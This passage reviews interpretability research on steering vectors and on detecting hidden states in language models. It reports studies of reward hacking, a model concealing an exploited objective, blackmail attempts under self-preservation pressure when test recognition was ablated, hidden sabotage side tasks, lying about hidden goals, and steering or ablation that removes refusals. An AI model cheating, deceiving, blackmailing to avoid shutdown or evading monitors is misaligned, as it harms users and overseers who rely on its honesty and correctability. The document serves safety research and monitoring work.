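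### Variation between prompts

A steering vector often has the opposite of the intended effect, even on questions like those used to compute it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested contrastive activation addition (CAA) on 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's personality, attitudes and potentially dangerous behavior. For each dataset, they computed a mean difference from 250 questions in Llama 2 7B Chat and added it at layer 13. On 500 other questions, they measured how far this shifted the model's scores toward the answer showing the behavior.

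On average, steering moved the scores in the intended direction, but it moved them the wrong way on about a third of the questions. The share of reversals ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

Changing the training prompts didn't help much. Braun and colleagues tried seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction and five worked examples. Vectors from the same questions but different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet no type clearly worked better than the others, and all seven tended to do well or badly on the same datasets. More data wouldn't have changed the vectors much, since vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 examples already had cosine similarities above 0.99.

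Reversals would occur even if the later layers were linear, because adding the vector would then change the score of "Yes" relative to "No" by the same amount on every question. A vector that favors "Yes" would steer the model toward the behavior on questions where "Yes" shows it and away from the behavior where "No" does. The later layers are not linear, so the effect can also depend on the rest of the prompt. The reversal rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes.

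Datasets that scored higher on either of two measures had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. The first measure is how closely the differences between individual pairs of activations agree with their average. The second is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the mean difference, calculated as the gap between the group averages divided by the spread within groups.

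A team can compute both measures before steering, but they describe a whole dataset, so they don't identify the individual questions on which steering will backfire. Sadeghi and Becker also found, with truthfulness in Gemma, that steering can work without good separation.

In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun argues that steering vectors are unreliable because a single added vector is too simple to approximate how a model represents many behaviors. That is plausible, but scattered differences could also mean that the questions in a dataset don't all measure the same behavior.

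### Does a cylinder explain the reversals?

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation. They treat the ideal steering vector for a given prompt as the axis of a cylinder. This vector runs from the model's current activation to one that would produce a fluent answer expressing the concept. A steering vector computed from other texts points partly along this axis and partly perpendicular to it.

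Under this hypothesis, the sideways part helps if it contains more of the target concept than of competing concepts. Otherwise, it delays or suppresses the target. Gao and colleagues describe the sideways part by its position in a plane perpendicular to the axis, and call the favorable regions of this plane "sensitive sectors". These sectors differ between prompts, so the same vector can work on one prompt and fail on another.

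They also prove that the axis and the steering vector don't determine which regions are favorable. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. For example, suppose a model has two dimensions and three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A difference of (0.6, 0.8) could come from one unit of the third concept, or from 0.6 units of the first plus 0.8 units of the second.

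Gao and colleagues tested the idea on 100 AxBench concepts in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and Llama 2 7B Chat. In Gemma, prompts with similar axes were no more likely than others to need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034). Shrinking the sideways part of the vector made the concept appear only at higher strengths but kept the output coherent for longer.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither is strong evidence for it. Noisy measurements of the required strength could also produce a correlation near zero. Shrinking the sideways part also shortens the whole vector. If the vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the axis, removing the sideways part halves its length. Almost any theory would predict that a weaker push delays both the concept and the breakdown.

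The hypothesis is therefore better seen as a possible explanation of reversals than as an established one. The proof rules out only predictions made from the axis and the steering vector. A researcher could still predict the effect of a small push on a specific prompt by computing the gradient of the answer's score on that prompt.

### From short answers to summaries

A direction can steer some tasks that look quite different from the texts used to compute it. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) computed mean differences from 100 pairs of texts and used them to steer summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They could control sentiment, topic and readability in all three, across 13 models from three families. For news summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average sentiment score rose from −0.08 to 0.20 when they added the vector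 at its natural length, and to 0.79 at double length. Asking the model for an optimistic summary gave 0.27.

Adding the vector barely changed toxicity until it was scaled to more than about twice its original size, by which point the text had badly deteriorated. The suggested explanation is that safety training counteracts the vector until it moves the activations far outside their normal range.

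At high strengths, the models also began to invent facts that fit the intended sentiment, and then to repeat words associated with it. A summary can therefore score well on the steered property and still be false. Combining the vector with a matching instruction allowed a lower strength. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the combination shifted sentiment as much at 0.5 as the vector alone did at about 1.5.

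### From chat to agents

A steering strength chosen in chat may not suit an agent, whose prompt contains tool descriptions, formatting rules and the results of earlier actions. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered six models to refuse requests or to stop refusing them, both in ordinary chat and in an agent setup with dummy tools. Pinto tried many strengths in both settings and compared each direction with at least five random directions of the same length.

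A common measure of transfer, the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat at one strength, varies widely with the strength chosen. For Qwen2.5 7B steered toward refusal, the ratio ranged from 10.05 to 0.84. In all five cases Pinto examined in detail, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others.

This can happen even if steering has the same maximum effect in both settings. If the agent responds at lower strengths, there will be a range where it already refuses often and the chat model hardly does, which gives a large ratio. At higher strengths both approach the maximum and the ratio falls toward 1. Pinto instead compares the midpoints of the two curves, meaning the strengths at which steering has half its full effect:

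| Model and goal | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, refuse | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, refuse | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, refuse | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, stop refusing | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 2 7B, stop refusing | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B, refuse | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

The directions still worked in agents, where their maximum effects were within 0.013 of those in chat on a scale from 0 to 1, but often at a different strength. For Qwen2.5 7B, reusing the chat strength would steer the agent up to almost three times as strongly as necessary.

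Only Llama needed a stronger push as an agent, and this difference was no longer clear under a stricter limit on which strengths to include, so there is little evidence that the shift can go either way. Pinto excluded two other cases because their midpoints were unreliable. One would have shown the largest increase, but only because the model's output had broken down. Pinto also tried and failed to predict the shift for new models, so for now a team has to measure it.

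*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that a direction for calling a tool stayed effective on new tasks, interfaces and phrasings of the request. The tests in new domains used the same direction but reset its strength using examples from the new domain.

A vector can strongly affect an agent's behavior without having the intended effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference on agent tasks. All five mainly made the model act more on its own and consult the user less. The persistence vector raised measured autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but measured persistence by only 0.52.

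The vectors did differ in which tools they made the model use. With the autonomy vector, code execution rose from 0% to 48% of tool calls, while with the tool-use vector, 88% of calls were web searches. Some of the overlap between traits comes from how they are measured, because autonomy and deference both depend on how often the model asks the user something. But this doesn't explain the persistence result. Measuring only the intended trait would have missed most of that vector's effects.

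### Steering with layer-to-layer Jacobians

Some directions are neither token-anchored nor data-derived, because they require no tokens and no labeled texts. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand look for the small changes at one layer that cause the largest changes at a later layer. For a given prompt, the Jacobian J maps a small change at the first layer to the resulting change at the later one. The unit vector v that maximizes ‖Jv‖ is called the top right singular vector of J.

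Suppose the Jacobian J triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The largest response then comes from a push along the first axis. Power iteration finds this direction without computing the whole Jacobian, by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by JᵀJ. Here, (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) and then (81, 1), pointing closer to the first axis each time. Ayyub and Strand's method, Power Steering, uses a version of power iteration that recovers several such vectors for a pair of layers in about 15 forward passes.

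Power Steering finds the pushes that produce the largest response of any kind, so the researcher doesn't choose the concept in advance. The Jacobian lens, by contrast, starts from a chosen token.

Ayyub and Strand compared the method with CAA on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's evaluations for risks from advanced AI. Their vectors had stronger effects than CAA's on the evaluation used to find them and transferred better to the others. This held both for the scores of the first answer token and for complete answers judged by another model. MELBO, a slower method that looks for large responses without a linear approximation, performed about as well as their method on token scores and slightly better on complete answers.

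The method can also work with very little data. Given a single request for a phishing email, it found vectors that stopped the model from refusing some other categories of harmful request in AdvBench, a standard test set.

However, the method returns several unlabeled vectors, each with an arbitrary sign, so someone still has to find out what each one does. Choosing the best by trial requires some measure of the desired behavior. Being able to choose from several vectors could also give the method an advantage over CAA, which produces only a single mean difference.

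Better transfer between the evaluations may not mean that the vectors capture each risk more accurately. A vector that changed the model's general willingness to comply with requests could affect results on several evaluations at once, much as the five agent vectors all affected autonomy. Ruling this out would require checking that the vectors don't change answers to unrelated questions.

### Between languages

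Ablating a refusal direction computed in one language can stop a model from refusing in another, if the model reliably refuses in the first. Wang and colleagues found that ablating a direction from German, Chinese or Thai made models comply with about 90% or more of harmful requests in every language tested. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) repeated the experiment with languages that have much less training data. Directions from English and Belarusian still produced at least 90% compliance in almost every language. But ablating the Bashkir direction made the model comply with only 6% of harmful requests in English, and ablating the Tajik direction raised this to only 33%.

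They attribute this to weak safety training in Bashkir and Tajik. If a model rarely refuses in a language, comparing harmful and harmless requests in that language gives little information about refusal. The invented-entity experiments with Gemma may have had the same problem. So it seems better to compute a direction in a language where the model shows the behavior clearly, then check it in the others.

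A direction's angle can change a lot between languages without changing its steering effect much. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* computed the mean difference between default answers and role-played ones in 31 languages, using Qwen3-32B. The cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and was generally lower for languages with fewer web pages. Chinese was an exception, at 0.621 despite its many web pages.

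Noise explains only a little of this. The directions from two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If the underlying English and Swahili directions were identical and the noise in each run was independent, their measured cosine would be about √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.93.

The English direction worked nearly as well as each language's own. In tests across nine languages, a jailbreak told the model to play a harmful character. Steering toward the assistant cut the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%, and steering away raised it to 58%. Steering away with the language's own direction produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering away with the English one.

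The English threshold transferred much worse. One safety method raises the activation along the assistant direction whenever it falls below a threshold. When the threshold was set on English text, the model's average default state was above it in English but below it in all 30 other languages. The method would therefore interfere with ordinary answers in those languages, even when nobody attempts a jailbreak.

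Directions that represent a language transfer less well to other languages. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) added such vectors while models solved math problems in 12 languages. Average accuracy was 65.9% with each language's own vector, 63.6% with the vector of the most similar language and 62.4% with a random vector. The similar language's vector was only 1.2 points better than the random one, and its benefit might have looked much larger without that comparison.

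The same study found much better transfer between tasks. Vectors computed on a test of logical inference raised Qwen2.5 7B's math accuracy from 73.6% to 77.0%, slightly more than vectors computed on the math problems did.

There is less evidence for directions based on words. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) computed sentiment directions from word lists and tested them in 11 languages. Lists from several languages worked better than English lists alone where training data was scarce, but some models still wrote many neutral texts in Hausa and Sundanese.

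J-lens vectors for English words can also affect answers in another language. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and swapped the J-lens vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer". Claude's answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long", but one example isn't enough to tell how often this works.

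### One swap, sixteen questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested much more systematically whether a J-lens vector works in different contexts. They chose four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, and wrote four questions for each category. The country questions included the capital, main language and continent. They then swapped the J-lens vectors of two items, such as France and China, in the same way for every question. If the later layers use the vector as a general representation of the country, the model should answer questions about France with China's capital, language and continent.

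Each category has 12 ordered pairs of items, so the 16 questions give 192 trials. The expected new answer became the model's top choice in 76 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, nearly all the country swaps worked and none of the number swaps did. Month and animal swaps worked in 34 of 96 trials, with months doing better than animals.

The country results are good evidence that one vector can work across contexts. The number results show that the same method doesn't work equally well for all concepts. Concepts with multi-token names need a different method.

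The best predictor of a swap's success was how strongly the model was already using the J-lens vector for the original item. Gurnee and colleagues measured this before any edit as the cosine between that vector and the residual stream, averaged over the positions of the item and of the answer. Countries had the highest cosines and number words the lowest. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the new answer often appeared lower among its candidates.

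This measurement is useful because a researcher can take it before steering. But part of the relationship follows from how the swap works, since exchanging two small amounts barely changes the activation. This would explain why doubling the edit produced 25 more successes. A low cosine could also mean that the model represents the item along another direction. If so, a stronger push along the J-lens vector might never work well. Adding the new item's vector at a fixed strength would help distinguish these cases.

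With only four categories, it is also hard to know how well the cosine would predict success for other kinds of concept.

### Between model families

Vectors from two models are not directly comparable, because the models can have different numbers of dimensions and use them differently. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their linear maps between models on 12,800 neutral texts. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) uses only 300 shared texts, called anchors.

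One method runs the same 300 anchors through every model and subtracts the average activation. It then describes each direction by its cosine with each anchor's activation, which gives a list of 300 numbers, and averages these lists over several source models. To rebuild the direction in a new model, it adds up that model's anchor activations, weighted by the averaged cosines. For example, if the refusal direction points toward an anchor about weapons and away from one about cooking in the source models, the rebuilt direction will tend to do the same in the new model.

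Kim and Han tested ten contrasts, including refusal, sentiment and flattery, in models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. They left out one model at a time and trained probes on the anchor coordinates of the others. For Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.95 and identified which of the ten contrasts a text belonged to 83% of the time. The results were only slightly worse with 75 anchors or two source models.

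Some of these contrasts can be detected from differences between datasets rather than from the intended concept. For toxicity, the positive texts are online comments and the negative ones are news articles, so a probe could succeed by recognizing news. Four of the contrasts compare different datasets in this way, and their average AUROC is 0.99. The six that draw both sides from the same dataset average 0.92, so most of the success remains without this shortcut.

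The rebuilt directions also steered Mistral. Raising the steering strength from −5 to +5 increased the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on prompts like those used for the direction, and by 43 and 46 points on two other test sets. These figures compare steering away from refusal with steering toward it, so the change from the unsteered model is smaller. Random directions had almost no effect. The rebuilt refusal direction was sometimes more effective than Mistral's own. Both the rebuilt directions and Mistral's own had inconsistent effects on bias.

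Gemma was an exception. The probes identified the right contrast for only 16% of its texts, compared with 10% for guessing, and their average AUROC was 0.74. The problem may be the anchor method rather than an unusual representation of the concepts in Gemma, because Sadeghi and Becker could use linear maps to transfer probes to and from a newer Gemma model fairly well.

Kim and Han describe the method as requiring no labeled examples for the new model. However, they chose each model's layer by how well its directions matched those of the other families, and computing those directions requires labeled examples. A team with no labeled examples for its model would have to choose the layer some other way, though the similarity between families was fairly stable across the middle layers.

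For a concept with a single-token name, fitting a Jacobian lens to the new model requires only unlabeled text and may be simpler than transferring a vector. The earlier test of J-lens vectors in 19 models suggests that this method usually works across models, at least for making a model say a chosen word. However, tokenizers differ, so a word that is a single token in one model may be several in another.

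## Detection experiments with a known answer

To test a detector, researchers need cases where they already know what it should find. They can write prompts that make a model work out a particular unstated fact, or train a model to have a known flaw. The value of either test depends on how closely it resembles the states that a safety team would want to catch.

### Recovering an unspoken concept

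The easiest test is whether a lens can find a concept that the model must have used to reach its answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ran this test on six sets of prompts, covering multi-step facts, associations, questions in several languages, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. The target concept was always a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They applied the lens at one chosen position in each prompt and counted the concept as recovered at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer.

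Each lens's score was the normalized area under its recovery rate, plotted against the logarithm of k. Suppose a lens recovers 40% of the concepts at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 90% at k = 100. Its recovery rate averages 0.55 over the first interval and 0.80 over the second. The two intervals are equally wide on a log scale, so the score is the average of these numbers, about 0.68. A lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

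The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry. In those two sets the next token was a period or a line break, and the tuned lens tends to return that token because it is trained to match the model's output.

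In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), another model was asked to think of a sport without naming it, and it described a boot hitting a "sphere". Midway through the network, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation at about 0.001.

These tests measure how often a lens misses a concept, but not how often it raises a false alarm. The researcher knows which word to look for, and that word would rarely reach the top ten by chance. Someone monitoring a model usually doesn't know which word to look for. They would read a list of tokens for every layer and position, and a suspicious word could turn up somewhere even if nothing was wrong. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) notes that Yan and colleagues' trimmed version of the lens returned fewer irrelevant tokens, which should reduce false alarms.

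### A failed replication on GPT-2

One attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, failed. In the version with 124 million parameters, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. In the version with 355 million parameters, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and did better by one rank at the other (220 versus 221). Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

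However, the main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. This part of the result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who had found that the Jacobian lens does poorly on this measure in Claude.

Another measure, the probability that each lens gave to the tokens one to five positions further on, is harder to dismiss. The Jacobian lens did worse on it in both models, although it includes effects on later tokens and so might be expected to do better. The gap was eight to nine nats in the smaller model, which means the Jacobian lens gave those tokens thousands of times less probability on average, and five to seven nats in the larger model.

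But predicting text is a different task from showing unspoken concepts, and many upcoming tokens are commas and other filler, so prediction results can mislead. In the replication, when the researcher kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries, the lens then won at 7 of 11 layers by ranking the same few filler tokens first. It produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts.

A small model is good for checking that the code and gradients are right. It can't show whether a lens recovers intermediate concepts unless the model computes them, and GPT-2 probably can't answer many multi-step questions. The logit lens also works fairly well on GPT-2, which leaves less to correct. Researchers studying puns in Qwen3.6-27B did reproduce findings from the Claude study, and they advise choosing test questions that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning.

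### Deception words in a reward-hacking model

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks. MacDiarmid's team first trained the model on synthetic documents describing reward hacking, which here means getting code marked as correct without solving the problem, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The model learned to cheat on many of them and became misaligned in other ways it hadn't been trained to be. Later safety training made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when working as a coding agent.

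The researchers compared the model after each of these stages with a baseline that had gone through none of them, using 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" were among the lens's top ten tokens in the middle layers at the start of the reply.

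One prompt asked for a function to validate credit card numbers. The researchers started the reply with "I" and read the lens at that word. The baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the readouts of the other three checkpoints were mostly words like "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately". This difference appeared across both kinds of coding prompt. It was weaker over the first 20 tokens that the models wrote themselves, and it was absent on prompts unrelated to code.

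The meaning of these words is unclear because they were already common after training on the synthetic documents, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the signal and safety training partly reduced it, so it roughly follows the misbehavior. But some of the signal could come from training on many documents about cheating. The experiment also doesn't show that the lens can detect when the model is about to cheat, since the words appeared even on requests with no test to game.

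### "Reward" and "bias" in a model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues trained another model to believe that reward models, which score answers during training, have biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and hide this from users.

Gurnee and colleagues checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the lens's top 25 tokens at the start of a reply. They used unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests where a bias applied, such as a recipe for banana bread, and questions about the model itself. The words appeared consistently in all three groups, most often where a bias applied. They never appeared in a baseline model without the objective. The logit lens didn't show them even in the model with the objective.

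This is the more impressive of the two results, because human auditors had to work hard to find the same objective. But Gurnee and colleagues knew the objective and looked for two words that describe it. Someone who didn't know it would have seen those words among "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might have thought "reward" was a normal part of how a trained model represents itself. The words stand out when compared with the baseline, but a safety team may not have a clean version of its own model to use for that comparison.

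### Are trained flaws too easy to read?

Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that make a model organism unrealistically easy to interpret. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms built from seven models. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each organism and its original model, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the averaged differences often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained to express love for cats, they decoded to words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

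An automated investigator with access to these readouts identified the broad training objective more than twice as well as one that could only prompt the models. It did over 30 times better on specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting that arises because all the training texts share a concept. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behavior less well.

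Such a trace could explain why "reward" and "bias" appeared even on an arithmetic question. Gurnee and colleagues interpret these words as a standing representation of the hidden objective, but the words could also be left over from the training texts. Running the lens on random web pages might help distinguish these explanations, because a leftover trace should appear there too. Such traces are useful if a team does have the original model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* applies lenses to the differences between two versions of a model to detect backdoors.

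Fine-tuning can also make a flaw harder to detect. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared up to seven methods of training each of three harmless quirks into a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, and found that interpretability results depended strongly on the method. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reanalyzed 19 of these models and found that the logit lens revealed more about a quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Models that had lost more of this knowledge were therefore worse test subjects, even when they showed the quirk just as often.

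Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens might also miss real misaligned behavior that a model has practiced enough, as it misses Claude's tracking of line length. In the reward-hacking model, the lens still showed deception words at the start of the reply, despite the model's extensive practice at coding. But the test didn't include a lens reading at the moment of cheating, so it only partly answers the objection.

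### Removing test recognition in a blackmail scenario

A model may behave well in a safety test only because it recognizes the test. Gurnee and colleagues studied this with a known scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. While Claude read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

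The researchers collected about 30 tokens that suggest an artificial situation, such as "fictional", "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark". They chose these from the lens's top 20 tokens on the same six versions of the scenario they later tested. They ablated the tokens' J-lens vectors in the middle layers at every position and ran each version 30 times.

| | No ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
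| Claude stated that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the runs were independent, a difference in blackmail rates this large would arise by chance about once in 5,000 experiments. The runs share six prompts, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Claude still refused in most of the ablated runs, usually because blackmail is wrong, so recognizing the test was only one reason for its good behavior.

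In both rows, the ablation might have worked by keeping Claude from writing that the scenario is a test, without removing any silent recognition that it is one. Ablating the vector for "fictional" makes Claude less likely to write "fictional", and if Claude doesn't write in its reasoning that the scenario is a test, it can't act on that sentence later.

The unablated runs give some evidence against this. In 29% of them, or about 52 runs, Claude never said it was in a test, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of those runs. At the 7% rate seen under ablation, there would have been about four attempts on average. Those runs may have differed in other ways, though. Ablating the same number of unrelated words for comparison would also help rule out general disruption as the cause.

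### Measuring test recognition in individual cases

A model's written output is becoming a poor guide to what the model has recognized. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

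Gurnee and colleagues built a J-lens score for this kind of recognition. It is the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". They compared it with natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), models trained to describe an activation in text. The NLA method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts as showing unspoken recognition of a test. The J-lens score separated these from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853.

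That would not be enough for an alarm. If both groups' scores are Gaussian with the same spread, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 44% of the flagged positions (86 of them) and raise nearly 4,700 false alarms. The NLA labels may also be wrong, so the AUROC measures agreement between two methods more than accuracy.

The score did respond as expected to other changes. In all six sets of evaluations, it rose when the researchers steered the model toward recognizing a test and fell when they steered it the other way. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the score in all eleven sets tried, and eight of the drops were statistically significant. But only 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher on average than ordinary Claude.ai conversations, so a low score doesn't show that a transcript comes from real use.

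*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gives a better test because it provides a label for each prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it thinks it is in an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They tried to predict whether the symbol would appear, using activations from before the answer began. They built every detector on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant.

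The table shows AUROCs measured just before the model starts reasoning. Both data-derived directions are mean differences. One compares the original model's reasoning that mentions a test with its reasoning that doesn't, and the other compares prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that announce real use.

| Prompts | Best J-lens readout | Mean difference from reasoning | Mean difference from announcements |
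|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user chats) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.485 |

No method was reliable. The BBH scores mean little, because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the lens clearly leads only on EvalAwareBench. It was also the best of 22 J-lens readouts, while the best probe was picked from only ten, so choosing the winner after seeing the results inflates the lens's score more. A third kind of detector, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, had a median of 0.632.

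The results depended heavily on the choice of words. The best readout used a long list of words about evaluation and real use, while one modeled on Anthropic's reached a median of only 0.531. A team without labels wouldn't know which list to trust.

The direction from announcements was close to useless as a detector, but it steered the model well. On real user chats, steering toward evaluation raised the share of answers with the symbol from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering toward real use cut it to 0.9%. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that a mean difference can steer a concept it barely detects.

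The symbol is also a limited label because it mostly tracks exam-like formats such as multiple choice. It doesn't track suspicion about a user's motives, the kind of recognition that matters more in a blackmail scenario.

### Deception probes at low false positive rates

Most data-derived detectors of deception are probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained their detectors on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model has reason to believe is false. The evidence against the statement is usually in the transcript itself, such as a tool result that contradicts the answer. The simplest detector averages linear probes from several layers. The most complex is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once.

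They tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a side task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". On 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

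At a 1% false positive rate, the difference was much larger. On the biggest Qwen model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than Kimi K3, a large language model that read the transcript. However, the researchers chose each threshold using the same steps they tested on, so the false positive rate on new tasks could be higher. In a second set of tasks with longer episodes, vaguer questions caused too many false alarms, so the researchers had to ask directly about "a hidden side task".

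On the larger models, the linear probes usually had an AUROC within 0.05 of the complex probes. The exception was Kimi K3 as an agent, where the linear probes reached 0.89 and the best probe reached 0.98. This gap suggests that a few fixed directions are sometimes too simple to capture deception, which may take different forms in the same model.

A text monitor can't catch a lie if the transcript contains no evidence of it. To study such cases, *Did you lie?* (2026) trained 13 models that have a hidden behavior and deny it when asked. One, for instance, assumes that every user is female. Probes had not worked well on these models. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried probes again on seven of them and on one model of their own. They compared each model's denial of its real goal with its honest denial of goals it didn't have, and removed the reasoning so that the text contained no evidence of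 the lie.

The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only lies where the model's removed reasoning had clearly revealed the goal. They also tried a much simpler method, which was to ask the model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the transformer probe.

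The eighth model promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. With a threshold set for 2% false positives, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers. The probe flagged the same denial only 2% of the time when the user was on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is serving free-tier users. If so, an audit that never triggers the harmful role could miss the problem, even with a good probe.

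*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that detection can fall sharply as the threshold gets stricter. Its probe for false statements by agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as GLM processed their transcripts, so it could detect only what GLM could infer from the text.

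### Sparse autoencoder features as detectors

There is less evidence on whether SAE features detect deception better than ordinary probes. In AxBench, which tested topic recognition, linear probes did slightly better than even the SAE features chosen for their detection accuracy. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares SAE features with ordinary activations on several types of lie. It reports AUROC and recall at a default probability threshold of 0.5, but leaves false positive rates to later work. Even a clear advantage for one method would therefore not show which to use in a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms.

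Neither SAE features nor J-lens readouts require anyone to name the concept in advance, so it is more natural to compare these two methods when used by someone who doesn't know what to look for.

### Giving the readouts to an auditor

Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated auditor six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model was representing, such as that it had planned a rhyme. The auditor could look up readouts at any token from the J-lens, SAE features or an NLA. Another model scored the auditor's verdicts from 0 to 10, giving half the points for the right answer and half for the evidence.

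The auditor did modestly better with the J-lens than with SAE features on four claims and worse on one. Its scores with the J-lens and the NLA were about the same on four of the six transcripts. On the other two, it scored much lower with the J-lens (4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9). In one of these, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night, and Claude replied in Russian. According to the NLA, the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens showed no Russian-related words there, and the auditor rejected the claim.

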